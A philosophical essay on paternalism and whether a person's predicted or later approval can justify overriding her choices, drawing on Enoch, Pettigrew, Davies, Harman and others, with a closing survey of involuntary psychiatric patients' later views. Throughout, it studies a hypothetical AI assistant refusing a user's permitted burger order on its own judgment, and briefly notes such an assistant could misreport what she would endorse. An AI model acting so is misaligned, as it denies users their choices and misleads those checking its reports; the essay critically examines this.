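The second reason consent matters is what Enoch calls sovereignty. A daughter worried about her parent's health refuses to pass the salt at dinner. The parent understands the risk and asks for it anyway. Wanting salt isn't anyone's deepest commitment, so the refusal doesn't alienate the parent from anything. The daughter still does wrong by refusing, because the decision belongs to her parent. It doesn't matter what the parent would have decided under other conditions. Enoch similarly argues that a dictatorship is still a dictatorship even if it governs in line with all its subjects' deep commitments.

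Alice's burger order is a lot like the salt case. If she has thought about her order, the assistant can be right that a better-informed Alice would approve of the refusal and still have no answer to her complaint that the choice was hers. Enoch allows that hypothetical endorsement might make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible. But it can take the place of a decision only where the person hasn't made one, as with the unconscious patient or the lettuce.

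Even then, the helper should be careful about what the person would be agreeing to. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. The fact that he would say yes doesn't justify failing to ask him.

### Choosing the conditions

Anyone who uses hypothetical endorsement has to choose the conditions under which the person answers. The best-known standard of this sort is Thaler and Sunstein's "better off, as judged by themselves", although Sunstein leaves open whether to use people's actual judgements or the ones they would make with full information and no biases. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reads it in the second way. On his reading, the person answers after the nudge, with all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs, unlimited powers of reasoning and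 no irrational habits of thought.

Nobody can put a real person in the idealized position, and describing it requires taking a side on which attitudes are rational. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and whom the government could nudge to pay £200. He cares far less about his retired self than about his present one. If this attitude is irrational, the idealized version of him drops it and is glad of the nudge, but if it is legitimate, he keeps it and is not glad. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational.

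The same disagreement can reverse the verdict on Alice's burger. Suppose that the pleasure of eating it is worth 10 to her, and that the expected harm to her health is worth 15 but lies twenty years away. (The numbers are invented.) Here are two sets of conditions for asking what she thinks of the refusal:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Her blood results and what they mean | The same |
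| Time to reflect | A full day | The same |
| Weight on harm in twenty years | 100 per cent | 40 per cent, as she prefers |
| Value of the burger | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Her verdict on the refusal | Endorses it | Rejects it |

Both sets are reasonable, the first because Alice at sixty will be just as real as Alice tonight, and the second because Alice has considered the matter and doesn't think she owes her older self equal treatment. More blood results won't settle the choice between them, because she has the same results in both cases.

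Pettigrew advises using the person's own view of what is rational in nearly every case, but not if she holds that view because of misleading evidence, such as a supposed expert's misdescription of the research. This seems right for someone who claims to respect Alice's ends, and it favours the second set. But it doesn't tell us how to arrive at the 10. If Alice has just had dinner, she may think a burger is worth only 5, and then she endorses the refusal even in the second column, since 5 − 6 is −1. Hunger might be a distortion that the conditions should remove, but it might also let her appreciate how good the burger would be, and one of the conditions Ben-Moshe mentions for an ideal self is full imaginative acquaintance with what it is judging.

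It also matters what Alice would be endorsing. She might be glad that she ate salad but not that the assistant made her. Pettigrew points out that some people would rather make their own mistakes than be steered to a better choice. To respect them, we have to ask whether they would be glad of the nudge itself, not just the choice it led to. For an override, we should ask whether Alice would endorse the assistant's refusal, knowing that she had asked.

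### Preferences that an intervention creates

So far, Alice has had a view about the burger that better conditions might reveal. In other cases the intervention creates the view. Sunstein describes Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have a risky operation. He has it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor recommends against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Whichever way the doctor steers him, he is equally content and, like Mary with her insurance plans, will agree that he is better off.

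Even an idealized Thomas, free of any bias from the doctor's framing, may have no settled preference to report. The economist Robert Sugden, quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, thinks the idea that people have such latent preferences has no basis in psychology. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) similarly objects that Thaler and Sunstein correct people's choices by reference to their "purified" preferences, although behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options to purify.

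The problem is worse when a choice changes someone's whole outlook. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who is deciding whether to adopt a child and currently prefers not to. If the government leaves him alone and he stays childless, he will go on preferring that and approve of not having been nudged. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will love the child and be very glad of the nudge.

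Idealizing him doesn't help. The new father isn't ignorant, hurried or confused, and his love for his child is not a bias that clear thinking would remove. Full information protects Alice's endorsement from a lie about food poisoning, but it can't protect an endorsement from values that the override itself produced. If the assistant refuses every burger for a year, Alice may come to find them greasy and approve of the refusals with all the facts in front of her. Had it delivered them, she might have approved of that just as clearly. (Measuring her approval against a no-action baseline would mean asking a third Alice, whom the assistant had left alone.)

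A natural fix is to require the person's endorsement both before and after the nudge. This rules out nudging the childless man to adopt, since he would object beforehand. But in Pettigrew's counterexample, another man rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will become much gloomier and rate them at 12 and 8. He prefers being a parent at both times, so the nudge passes the test, yet it takes him from a life he rates at 120 to one he rates at 12. It would surely be better to leave him childless with a slight regret. Asking which option he prefers at each time doesn't measure how far the nudge lowers his view of his whole life.

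Paul and Sunstein suggest that a direct comparison of welfare might decide such cases, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. In his earlier paper, Sunstein admitted that it may not be very comforting when a nudge passes the test by changing people's preferences. He recalls the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith has learned to love Big Brother. But if the person would endorse either life and the helper compares their welfare to choose between them, the choice depends on the helper's account of welfare. Avoiding that was a large part of the reason for asking what the person would endorse.

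### When an AI supplies the answer

In Thaler and Sunstein's test, as Pettigrew describes it, the person doing the nudging works out what the other person would say without asking her. They can use her statements and past choices as evidence, and those of other people. If she hasn't made up her mind about something, the evidence will almost certainly be statistical: most people like her who thought about it reached a certain view, so she probably would too. Pettigrew denies that such predictions treat people as unfree, which is fair. I can predict that you will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying that you are free to choose the pain.

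When the predictor is an AI system, the more serious problem is that nobody can observe the answer it is predicting. Suppose an assistant overrides 100 people's requests and predicts that 90 of them will approve by Friday. If only 60 do, anyone who asks them can find out that the prediction was wrong. Now suppose it predicts that 90 *would* approve if they were informed and thinking clearly. If 60 approve on Friday, the prediction could still be right, because 30 of the others might have been tired or missing some fact. It could also be badly wrong, and nobody could tell which from the Friday answers alone.

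Alice is in a weak position to correct the assistant's judgment about what she would endorse. If she says on Friday that she has read her blood results and still wanted the burger, the assistant can treat this as a sign that she needs longer to reflect. She has authority over what she thinks now, but her opinion about what she would think under ideal conditions is just one piece of evidence, and the assistant may have much more. Her "no" would count against the refusal under a test of actual endorsement, but under the hypothetical test, the assistant that refused her also decides how much her "no" counts.

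An assistant that needs Alice's actual endorsement and can't earn it has to change her mind, perhaps by lying to her. If it needs only her hypothetical endorsement, it can leave her mind alone and misreport what she would say. This is easier and harder to catch, because she remains angry while the assistant reports that she would approve. An honest assistant can also misjudge what users would say. If its data come mostly from people who stayed on a diet plan, it will have heard little from those who gave up, and may overestimate how many users would thank it.

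Claims about what a person would endorse are easier to check when the conditions are modest. If an assistant claims that Alice would approve after seeing her blood results and sleeping on it, it can show her the results and ask in the morning, or an outside auditor can do the same with a few hundred users. Nobody can run that test for an Alice with unlimited reasoning power and no biases. More ideal conditions screen out more ignorance and haste, but they also make the result harder to check. An assistant that acts against people's requests should probably have to use conditions that a real person can meet, even though a real person will sometimes still be wrong.

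Ben-Moshe similarly advises doctors to act as internal paternalists only if they, or others such as the patient's surrogates, know the patient well and talk things through with him at length, and to be wary of imposing their own values. For Alice's assistant, this would mean saying in advance how much discussion it will take before it accepts that she really does want the burger. Alice could use the discussion to show that the assistant's estimate of her preferences is wrong, but a persuasive assistant could also use those extra hours to change her preferences until they match the estimate.

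Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge people towards ends they haven't yet set only if they would have set the same ends themselves, and says this rule strongly limits what a powerful actor can do. The rule has that effect if someone else can tell when the government has broken it. But if the assistant that wants to refuse Alice's order is also the only judge of what she would have chosen, it decides for itself whether it has followed the rule.

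## Whether a person's future values can justify acting against present ones

Alice at sixty will probably exist, unlike a perfectly informed and unbiased Alice, and she will have to live with whatever health Alice at forty leaves her. If she is going to think that her younger self had the wrong priorities, a helper might justify overriding what Alice asks for at forty by appealing to values that a real person will later hold.

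*Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* (Davies 2017) defends overriding a person's present values in some cases on the basis of her future ones. These overrides are hard paternalism because the person understands what she is choosing, and strong paternalism because they go against her current ends. Davies aims to justify them without claiming that the person is mistaken about her own good, even if what is good for her depends entirely on her own attitudes.

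### Evaluative shift

Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) criticizes Feinberg's view that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". Arneson gives the example of a teenager who overreacts to a moderate setback, no longer sees any worth in his life and decides to kill himself. If a person's sovereignty over his life had no limits, we would have to let the boy die. Arneson thinks we should stop him, because his life is worth an enormous amount and stopping him may reduce his self-determination very little.

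Davies agrees that we should stop the boy but gives a different reason. Arneson's reason depends on the rest of us knowing better than the boy what his life is worth, which is what opponents of paternalism object to. Davies appeals to the likelihood of an evaluative shift, a large change in a person's outlook on what is good for them. The boy will probably come to want his life and to regard his earlier wish as a mistake. By contrast, doctors in Belgium reportedly granted a woman with depression the right to end her life because she was unlikely to improve. Davies suggests that if that decision was reasonable, it was because she couldn't expect such a shift.

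The boy's wish might be too unstable to count as what he really wants. The other main example, which Davies takes from the philosopher Bou-Habib, avoids this problem. A young woman cares mostly about her youth and will accept a large loss in old age for a small gain now. She saves nothing and neglects her health in ways that won't trouble her for decades. Her outlook is stable and may change only slowly over a lifetime. At seventy she may still endorse her choice, or she may reject the values behind it.

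Rejecting her old values is different from regretting the outcome, since someone who takes a sensible risk and loses can regret the result and still think the risk was worth taking. The woman's change of heart also doesn't show that she was ignorant. At twenty-five she might have foreseen both her poverty and her regret, and still thought a good youth was worth them. If so, more information wouldn't have changed her mind, and a helper can't justify making her save by saying that she would have agreed if informed.

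### Arrogance, well-being and respect

Davies argues that three common objections to paternalism lose much of their force when someone's values are going to change. One is that paternalists are arrogant, since each of us knows our own feelings and circumstances best. But we have this advantage only for the values we hold now. A woman of twenty-five can't tell by looking inward what she will care about at seventy, and people who have watched others grow old may predict it better. If she admits that her values will change but insists that the change will be a mistake, Davies thinks she is dismissing her older self's sincere judgement much as a paternalist would dismiss hers.

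This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that the older woman is the better judge of her own interests at seventy. But the younger woman can accept that and still deny that those interests should outweigh the ones she has now. Her denial is a judgement about how to weigh one part of her life against another, and statistics on how people's values change cannot refute it.

Another objection is that people live better when they run their own lives, either because they dislike interference or because running one's own life is part of a good life. Davies replies that if we never interfere with the young woman, she will have all of her control over her life while she is young. At seventy she will have a new view of how to live but lack the money and health to act on it. Making her save takes some control from her at twenty-five and gives her some back later.

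The remaining objection is that paternalism is disrespectful. Seana Shiffrin argues that a paternalist slights a person's capacity to judge or to act, whereas persuasion gives her reasons and leaves the decision to her. Davies answers that someone who makes the woman save need not think her judgement is defective, because they are taking into account both the judgement she makes at twenty-five and the conflicting one she makes at seventy. Davies would not make her save if she were going to keep her youthful outlook for life.

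Overriding someone's request requires a positive reason, even when the objections to doing so are weak. Davies finds that reason in a general duty to prevent or relieve suffering when the sufferer can't do it herself. The woman at seventy can't go back and open a savings account. Other people could wait and rescue her then, which wouldn't be paternalistic because she would welcome the help. But rescuing her might cost them far more than making her save, and Davies thinks they may choose the cheaper course if both are permissible. This appeal to cost relies on other people's interests as well as hers. If an assistant refuses Alice's request for a burger partly to spare her insurer the cost of heart surgery, it is no longer acting only for her good.

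A reviewer of the paper asked why we should defer to a person's later values when we wouldn't defer to her earlier ones. If someone used to want an intervention at a certain time but opposes it when the time comes, nobody would go ahead out of respect for her earlier outlook. Davies replies that in this case all the harms and benefits fall on the person who is now objecting, whereas the woman of seventy has to live with what her younger self did. If an override would have no effect on a person after her values changed, not even making her ashamed, her later values would give no reason for it. So Davies thinks future approval can help justify an override only if the person who approves would otherwise bear the harm.

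### Shifts that may never happen

We can rarely be certain that someone's values will change, and some people keep a youthful outlook into old age. Davies therefore extends the argument to cases where a change in values is only a risk. We sometimes stop people from endangering others even when no harm would in fact have followed. Similarly, we may sometimes stop a person from risking a bad old age that she would bitterly reject.

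The comparison has an obvious weakness. A risk of harm matters even if the harm never comes, but an outlook that nobody will ever hold doesn't seem to deserve respect. Davies accepts this and says the respect is for the actual person. If we ignored every way that person might change, we would be treating her future preferences as important only when they agreed with her present ones.

If any possible change in a person's values could justify overriding her choice, a helper could forbid almost anything. Davies gives the example of Jane, who wants a tattoo that she may later find crass and offensive, and says that we shouldn't stop her from getting it. Even if she changes her mind, the tattoo is unlikely to prevent her from living by her new values, and many people never regret their tattoos. Overriding a choice is more plausibly justified when there is a considerable risk that the person will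 both repudiate it and fall below some minimum standard of living. Davies doesn't say how large the risk must be or where to set the minimum.

One burger is more like Jane's tattoo than like a lifetime without savings. Even if Alice strongly disapproves of it at sixty, it won't determine how she lives, so this argument doesn't justify Monday's refusal. The argument might support a policy of refusing such orders for years if her doctor expects that her diet will otherwise leave her unable to climb stairs. But with a policy that lasts for years, the assistant has plenty of time to discuss it with her first.

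### Pettigrew's weighing of selves

When present and future outlooks conflict, Davies recommends looking at which stage of life would suffer the greater loss. Pettigrew offers a more exact proposal for people making their own choices. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) observes that the usual theory of rational choice tells us to act on our beliefs and values, but leaves unclear which values to use when they change. In a short account of the book, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew treats a person as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. Pettigrew proposes that she score each option by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves think of it.

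In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values self-direction nearly as much as conformity, so conservation work suits her and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

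Some invented numbers show how the averaging works. Ignore her past selves, and suppose that conservation scores 8 both by her present values and by the values she would have later in that job. Police work scores 3 by her present values and 9 by the values she would acquire in the police. If *w* is the weight on her future self, the scores are:

- Conservation: 8(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 8
- Police: 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*

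With equal weights, police work scores 6 and she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher than conservation only if *w* is above 5/6. Someone who considers only how she will later rate the job she took is setting *w* to 1, and someone who thinks only her present values matter is setting it to 0. Most people would probably want a weight in between, at least for their own careers.

The weights given to present and future values matter even when a person's values change with age rather than because of the choice. Pettigrew also describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He favours this now, but he knows that by then he will want his children to have the money. He should sign if only his present values count, but not if only his future ones do.

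Aneri and Fernando can each set their own weights. If a careers adviser enrolled Aneri in the police against her wishes because she would come to like it, the adviser would be setting the weight *w* for her, and averaging doesn't give the adviser the right to do that. The adviser would also need to put the scores of the present and future Aneri on a common scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. A helper can use the method to show how an override depends on the weights, but needs another argument for choosing them.

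### Gladness that doesn't justify the choice

Even if a helper correctly predicts someone's later preferences, and those preferences are perfectly reasonable, it doesn't follow that she should act on them now. Harman argues for this by comparing two pieces of reasoning that look the same. In one, Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realizes that working will seem the better choice tomorrow, and concludes that it is right to work. In the other, a fourteen-year-old girl realizes that if she has a baby now she will love the child and be glad she had it, and concludes that she should have one. The first is good reasoning and the second is plainly bad. The girl's reasoning goes like this:

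1. Having decided to conceive now, I can predict that I will later prefer to have done so.
2. That preference will be reasonable, and I won't be worse informed or a worse judge when I have it.
3. If a person can predict a later preference of this sort, she should have the same preference now.
4. So I should now prefer to conceive.
5. So I should conceive.

Harman accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, a principle the paper calls Reflection for Desires. The principle is appealing because it resembles one about beliefs. If I know that better evidence will convince me tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, I should arguably believe it today. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so it makes sense to treat a better-informed future self as an expert. Preferences are different because what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. The mother can't reasonably wish at thirty that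 she hadn't had the boy she loves, but at fourteen she has no such boy to love, so she can't use her later love as a reason to conceive.

Harman thinks the mother's gladness need not be unreasonable or a sign that love has clouded her judgement, because she can see her situation clearly. She may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still prefer the life that has her son in it. She then endorses what happened without endorsing her choice. In a later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) imagines such a mother saying that she shouldn't have had a child as a teenager, that she is glad she did, and that she would never recommend it.

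Forgetting that she would be glad either way only partly explains the girl's mistake. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and will be glad of that too. But if being glad either way made both choices reasonable, it would be reasonable for her to conceive at fourteen, and it isn't. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet, and who would make the whole family considerably worse off by having a fifth. If she had the baby, she would be more intensely glad of it than she would ever be of having been prudent. An assistant that always chose the option its user would later thank it for most warmly would encourage Mary to have another child.

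Later gladness can mislead even when it doesn't come from loving a new child. Harman uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which you might have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday you would choose Sunday. But if you wake on Sunday morning unable to remember whether you have had the operation, you will hope you had the worse one on Saturday, because then it would be over. Harman thinks neither preference need be irrational. If you had asked for Sunday but the surgeon operated on Saturday anyway, you might be glad on Sunday morning, even though the surgeon had put you through more pain than necessary.

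Harman still thinks that a prediction that a person will be glad of a choice is usually evidence that the choice is right, though it doesn't make the choice right. For example, working on a paper improves it, which is both why the work is the right choice and why the writer will be glad she did it. The evidence fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, depend on misleading information, or come from love for someone. It also fails if the person would be glad only because she can't identify with who she would otherwise have become.

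A helper can partly check for these failures by asking why the person approves, as Harman recommends when people tell us how good their lives are. If Alice says on Friday that she slept better and her stomach didn't hurt, she is describing benefits the assistant could have cited on Monday. If she says after a year without burgers that she can't imagine being someone who eats them, she may be sincere, but she has said little about whether the assistant improved her life.

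### Being glad of what someone else did

Harman's examples mostly concern people choosing for themselves. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks whether one may do something to another person because "you'll be glad I did it". This is closer to the position of Alice's assistant, although Howard focuses on parents and children to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide.

Howard criticizes the most plausible form of the idea, in which the child must come to endorse the decision reasonably and with adequate knowledge. Much as Chwang separated consent from gratitude, Howard doesn't count pleasure in the result as endorsement, such as a daughter's delight when her father quadruples her college fund on slot machines.

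Even in this form, the reasoning can support terrible decisions. Howard retells A. J. Liebling's story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father loved clowning and could have predicted his son's gratitude, but he obviously still shouldn't have broken the boy's legs.

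A person's later approval may help justify an act even if the act produced that approval, since all our values have causes. A woman who learned the piano unwillingly as a child, for example, can now give her own reasons for being glad of the lessons. John Rawls took roughly the opposite view in discussing a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The psychiatrist says that the patient will be glad of the treatment, but his only explanation is that he will have treated her. Howard agrees that this is no justification if the psychiatrist has simply implanted her approval.

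Howard thinks the real mistake is to predict the person's attitude to only one course of action. This can happen without any deep change in values. If you could spend the evening on a paper or with an old friend, you might be glad of whichever you chose, so the fact that you would be glad of working doesn't show that working is better. To justify an act by someone's future attitudes, the helper must predict that she would reasonably be glad of it and also that she would reasonably regret its not happening. For Alice's order, there are four possibilities:

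| If the assistant refuses | If the assistant orders the burger | What her future attitudes support |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad it refused | She regrets that it ordered | Refusing |
| She is glad it refused | She is glad it ordered | Neither |
| She regrets that it refused | She regrets that it ordered | Neither |
| She regrets that it refused | She is glad it ordered | Ordering |

Milo in *The Phantom Tollbooth* fits the third row, since he longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Paul and Sunstein found the second row's pattern in life-changing nudges, and it also fits a case that Howard takes from Harman. The parents of a deaf baby called Stevie have to decide whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that helps many deaf people perceive speech. Stevie will probably grow up glad of whichever choice they make. Harman believes that growing up deaf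 is worse for a child, which Howard and many deaf people dispute, but both philosophers reject the argument that Stevie's future gladness justifies the choice. Howard adds that being glad either way doesn't make the options equally good, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

If Alice is in the second row, her gladness doesn't show whether the assistant should have refused. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 users approve after an assistant refuses their orders, and 85 of 100 similar users approve when it simply places the order. The 80 approvals are then no evidence that refusing was better. The assistant can observe only one of the two futures for each user, so Howard can't learn from even a truthful report of Alice's approval whether she would also have approved of the other outcome.

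Besides refusing or obeying, the assistant could remind Alice of her earlier instruction, ask whether she still wants the burger, and do what she says. If she would later be glad of that too, her approval of a refusal gives the assistant no reason to refuse rather than ask.

The clown would probably have been glad either way too, but Howard doesn't think this made his father's two options equally justified. By breaking the boy's legs, the father took away many of the lives his son could have led. The son's gladness might then be what Jon Elster calls an adaptive preference, in which a person unconsciously adjusts what he wants to what is left. The father can't tell such gladness apart from mere acceptance of a bad situation. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, he doesn't have this reason to distrust the boy's later gladness. The same reasoning counts against refusing a person's requests for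 a long time. After a year in which Alice couldn't order burgers, she might have talked herself out of wanting them. If the assistant had placed her orders, she could still have asked for a salad at any time.

The comparison supports one of Davies's examples better than the other. The woman who lives for her youth belongs in the first row, if age will change her values whatever anyone does. At seventy, she will be glad if somebody made her save, and if nobody did, she will wish somebody had. The suicidal teenager will be glad if we stop him, but if we don't, he won't be alive to regret it. We therefore can't make the comparison in the case where intervention seems most clearly right, and the argument for stopping him has to rest on something else, such as the value of the life he would lose.

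### Whether a refusal settles the matter

Suppose Alice really is in the first row, so she would be glad if the assistant refused and would regret the burger if it didn't. She is still an adult who placed an order, and she never made the assistant her guardian. Some philosophers think this is enough to rule out refusing her, however accurately the assistant predicts what she will think.

Shiffrin was concerned with the attitude a paternalist shows towards a competent person. In *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), Jonathan Parry argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their *good*, similar to the control each of us has over how others may use our body and property. On his view, someone who tries to benefit a person without adequately consulting her will is trespassing. An assistant that improves Alice's health against her wishes is then like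 a neighbour who repaints her house without asking. The neighbour wrongs her even if she loves the colour, because the house is hers.

In *Paternalism and Exclusion*, a critical discussion of such views, Van Oosterum calls them exclusionary because they rule out acting for a person's benefit in certain circumstances. The paper separates versions about the helper's motives, which Enoch and Daniel Groll defend, from versions about what can justify the act, which include Parry's earlier work. The difference matters for software because it may be unclear whether an assistant has motives. We can still apply the justificatory version, on which Alice's health doesn't count in favour of refusing her order once she has insisted on it.

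The best reply develops a point that Davies makes about respect. We can stop people from harming others without thinking them incompetent or irrational, so interference is not always an insult. And if people have a right to control their own good, the woman of seventy has it too. Her younger self is using up the older woman's good without consulting her. Letting the younger woman's refusal settle everything assumes that the earlier outlook should always win, and Davies sees no reason why coming first should matter so much.

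This is a good answer to Shiffrin, because a helper can sincerely think that the young woman is competent and still care about what happens to her later. It is less successful against Parry. Ownership normally includes the power to make decisions that bind us later. A woman who sells her house at twenty-five doesn't need the agreement of herself at seventy. A helper also can't consult the woman of seventy, who doesn't exist yet, and must rely on a forecast that nobody can yet correct. When only a burger is at stake, Alice's refusal should be decisive. It is harder to believe that a refusal at twenty-five should be decisive when it would lead to decades of poverty. Even then, a helper needs strong evidence that the woman's values will change whether or not anyone interferes.

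### A reason or a sign of one

Much of the disagreement is about whether predicted approval can itself be a reason for an override or is only a sign of other reasons. Harman treats it as a sign. Howard mostly agrees where parents are deciding for children, but allows that it is sometimes a reason. For example, if you are wondering whether to sing at a karaoke night, knowing that you will be glad if you do and sorry if you don't may be reason enough to sing. Davies holds that a person's later outlook counts in its own right as long as she will have to live with the results.

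Suppose somebody forced two women to save at twenty-five, and at seventy they have the same pension, the same flat and the same health. One has come to value her old age and is glad, while the other still thinks that youth is what matters and is furious about the parties and travel she missed. If approval is only a sign of how well the saving turned out, it might seem that we can ignore what each woman thinks once we know her circumstances. Davies could defend both overrides if, at twenty-five, each woman ran a serious enough risk of later rejecting her values and facing a very bad old age. But only the first woman came to hold the outlook that the saving was meant to serve, and it is hard to believe that this difference doesn't matter.

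Someone who treats approval as a sign can say the two cases differ because the second woman is worse off, having paid for something she doesn't want. Harman mentions that if well-being consists in satisfied desires, a person's future desires can help make an act right. The two sides would then agree about these women but still disagree about a helper who talks the second one into being glad. If approval is a sign, her gladness is no evidence that he was right to make her save, because he would have produced it whether or not he was right. If approval is a reason, he seems to have created his own justification forty-five years after acting, unless people who hold this view can explain why approval produced that way doesn't count.

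## What people treated against their will say afterwards

Psychiatrists sometimes keep people in hospital against their will, partly because they expect them to agree later that it was right. Most patients eventually go home, and researchers can then ask them what they think of the decision. Their answers are the most direct evidence of how often people later endorse being overridden.

### Stone's "thank you" theory

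Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, argued in a 1975 book that civil commitment is justified partly by the gratitude expected from patients. *Mental Health and Law* (Peele, 1976) explains the idea that commitment is acceptable if a patient, once rational again, would thank the doctors for locking her up and treating her against her will. This resembles Gerald Dworkin's wager, with a psychiatrist in place of the parent.

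Jonas Robitscher's 1978 review of the book in *Book Reviews* quotes Stone's own test, which is whether a "reasonable man" with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with known results. This is a form of hypothetical endorsement, so nobody has to ask the patient. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law.

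Real commitments often don't meet these conditions. Many laws allow doctors to detain people for being dangerous to others, and some patients get little useful treatment. If such a patient is not grateful, Stone can say the theory never covered her. The follow-up studies therefore show how patients judge commitment as hospitals practise it, but they are not an exact test of Stone's theory.

### How many approve

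*Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission* (Katsakou and Priebe, 2006) reviewed 18 studies and found that between 33 and 81 per cent of involuntary patients later thought that the admission was justified, that the treatment had helped, or both. The range is wide partly because researchers asked different questions at different times.

Some studies tested whether patients changed their minds. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, interviewed patients at a state hospital and again at discharge. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission to two American hospitals, and again after they had gone home. Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*,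 gave a similar questionnaire to people with eating disorders. The adults in that study were legally voluntary patients, though often under pressure from family or doctors, and a parent had admitted each minor.

Other studies asked people only for their later opinion. Edelsohn and Hiday (1990), in *Civil Commitment*, telephoned people in North Carolina six months after their commitment hearings. Hospitals had held all of them for at least five days, and the courts then released some and ordered outpatient treatment for others. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2009), in *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation*, followed people detained at 22 English hospitals. They asked patients to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted ratings above 5 as approval. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission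 and Treatment Outcomes* (2016) gives results from ten European countries.

| Study | When patients answered | How many answered | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and Golowka | At discharge | 60 of 104 | 15 of nearly 40 involuntary patients who had doubted the value of hospital now found it helpful |
| Edelsohn and Hiday | Six months after the hearing | 187 of 1,226 | 58% called commitment necessary |
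| Gardner and colleagues | About a month after discharge | 270 of 433 | 33 of 64 who had denied needing hospital (52%) now said they had needed it |
| Guarda and colleagues | Two weeks into treatment | 139 of 299 | 20 of 46 who had not agreed that they needed hospital (43%) now agreed |
| Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues | One year after admission | 396 of 1,570 | 40% thought the admission justified |
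| *Use of Coercive Measures* | Three months after admission | 1,353, or 67% of those first interviewed | 63% approved of the admission |

Approval also varies by country. When researchers put the same question to involuntary patients in eleven European countries after three months, 46 per cent of those at the Swedish site called the admission right, compared with 86 per cent at the Italian one. Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and social background did not explain the variation between countries, but differences in laws, hospital practice or national habits in answering questionnaires might.

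### Needing treatment and being grateful for force

A patient can say that she needed treatment without agreeing that the doctors were right to force it on her. She may think they should have spent another hour trying to persuade her. Or she may accept that force was necessary and still not feel like thanking anyone.

Gardner and colleagues found that half of the patients who had denied needing hospital later changed their minds. But patients' ratings of how much coercion they had experienced did not fall, and their feelings about the admission did not improve. The researchers conclude that the name "thank you" theory is somewhat misleading, because there was little sign that coerced patients became grateful, even if they decided that they had needed to be in hospital.

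*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023) reports that about two-thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognized at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been there. Either figure could truthfully be reported as the group's approval rate.

Of the people Edelsohn and Hiday interviewed, 58 per cent called commitment necessary, but only 25 per cent thought they had been dangerous, which was part of the legal case for committing them. And 29 per cent said the experience was definitely degrading. In a Swedish study described in *Coercion in psychiatric care* (2010), 51 per cent of committed patients said they had been violated as a person. So did 38 per cent of voluntary patients, which suggests that much of the injury comes from how hospitals treat people after admitting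 them.

Anorexia is a useful case because it often affects what a patient values as well as what she believes. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women with current or recent anorexia. All of them accepted compulsion to save a life, and many who had fought their own treatment were grateful for it in hindsight. But most opposed formal compulsion when the patient's life was not at risk, because they thought recovery needed her cooperation. Only two of the 29 had been under a compulsory order, although 15 described some loss of choice. They cared most about whether they trusted the people making the decisions.

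In a newer study, *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026), over half of the participants had undergone formal compulsory treatment. Participants generally viewed inpatient care negatively, but many acknowledged afterwards that it had been necessary, particularly to restore their nutrition. So some people are grateful for being kept alive, but their gratitude is poor evidence about overriding a person's request when less is at stake.

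The 0-to-10 question used in England comes closest to asking whether the override was right, but a patient could answer 7 because they think the doctors acted well or merely because they are glad of the result. None of these studies asked patients whether they had given up their complaint, so the figures can't be read as rates of subsequent consent.

### The patients who didn't answer

In the English study, about 158 of the 396 people who answered after a year, or 40 per cent, approved. If all the other 1,174 eligible patients disapproved, the true rate would be 10 per cent, and if they all approved, 85 per cent. Neither extreme is at all likely, but the true rate could be well above or below 40 per cent.

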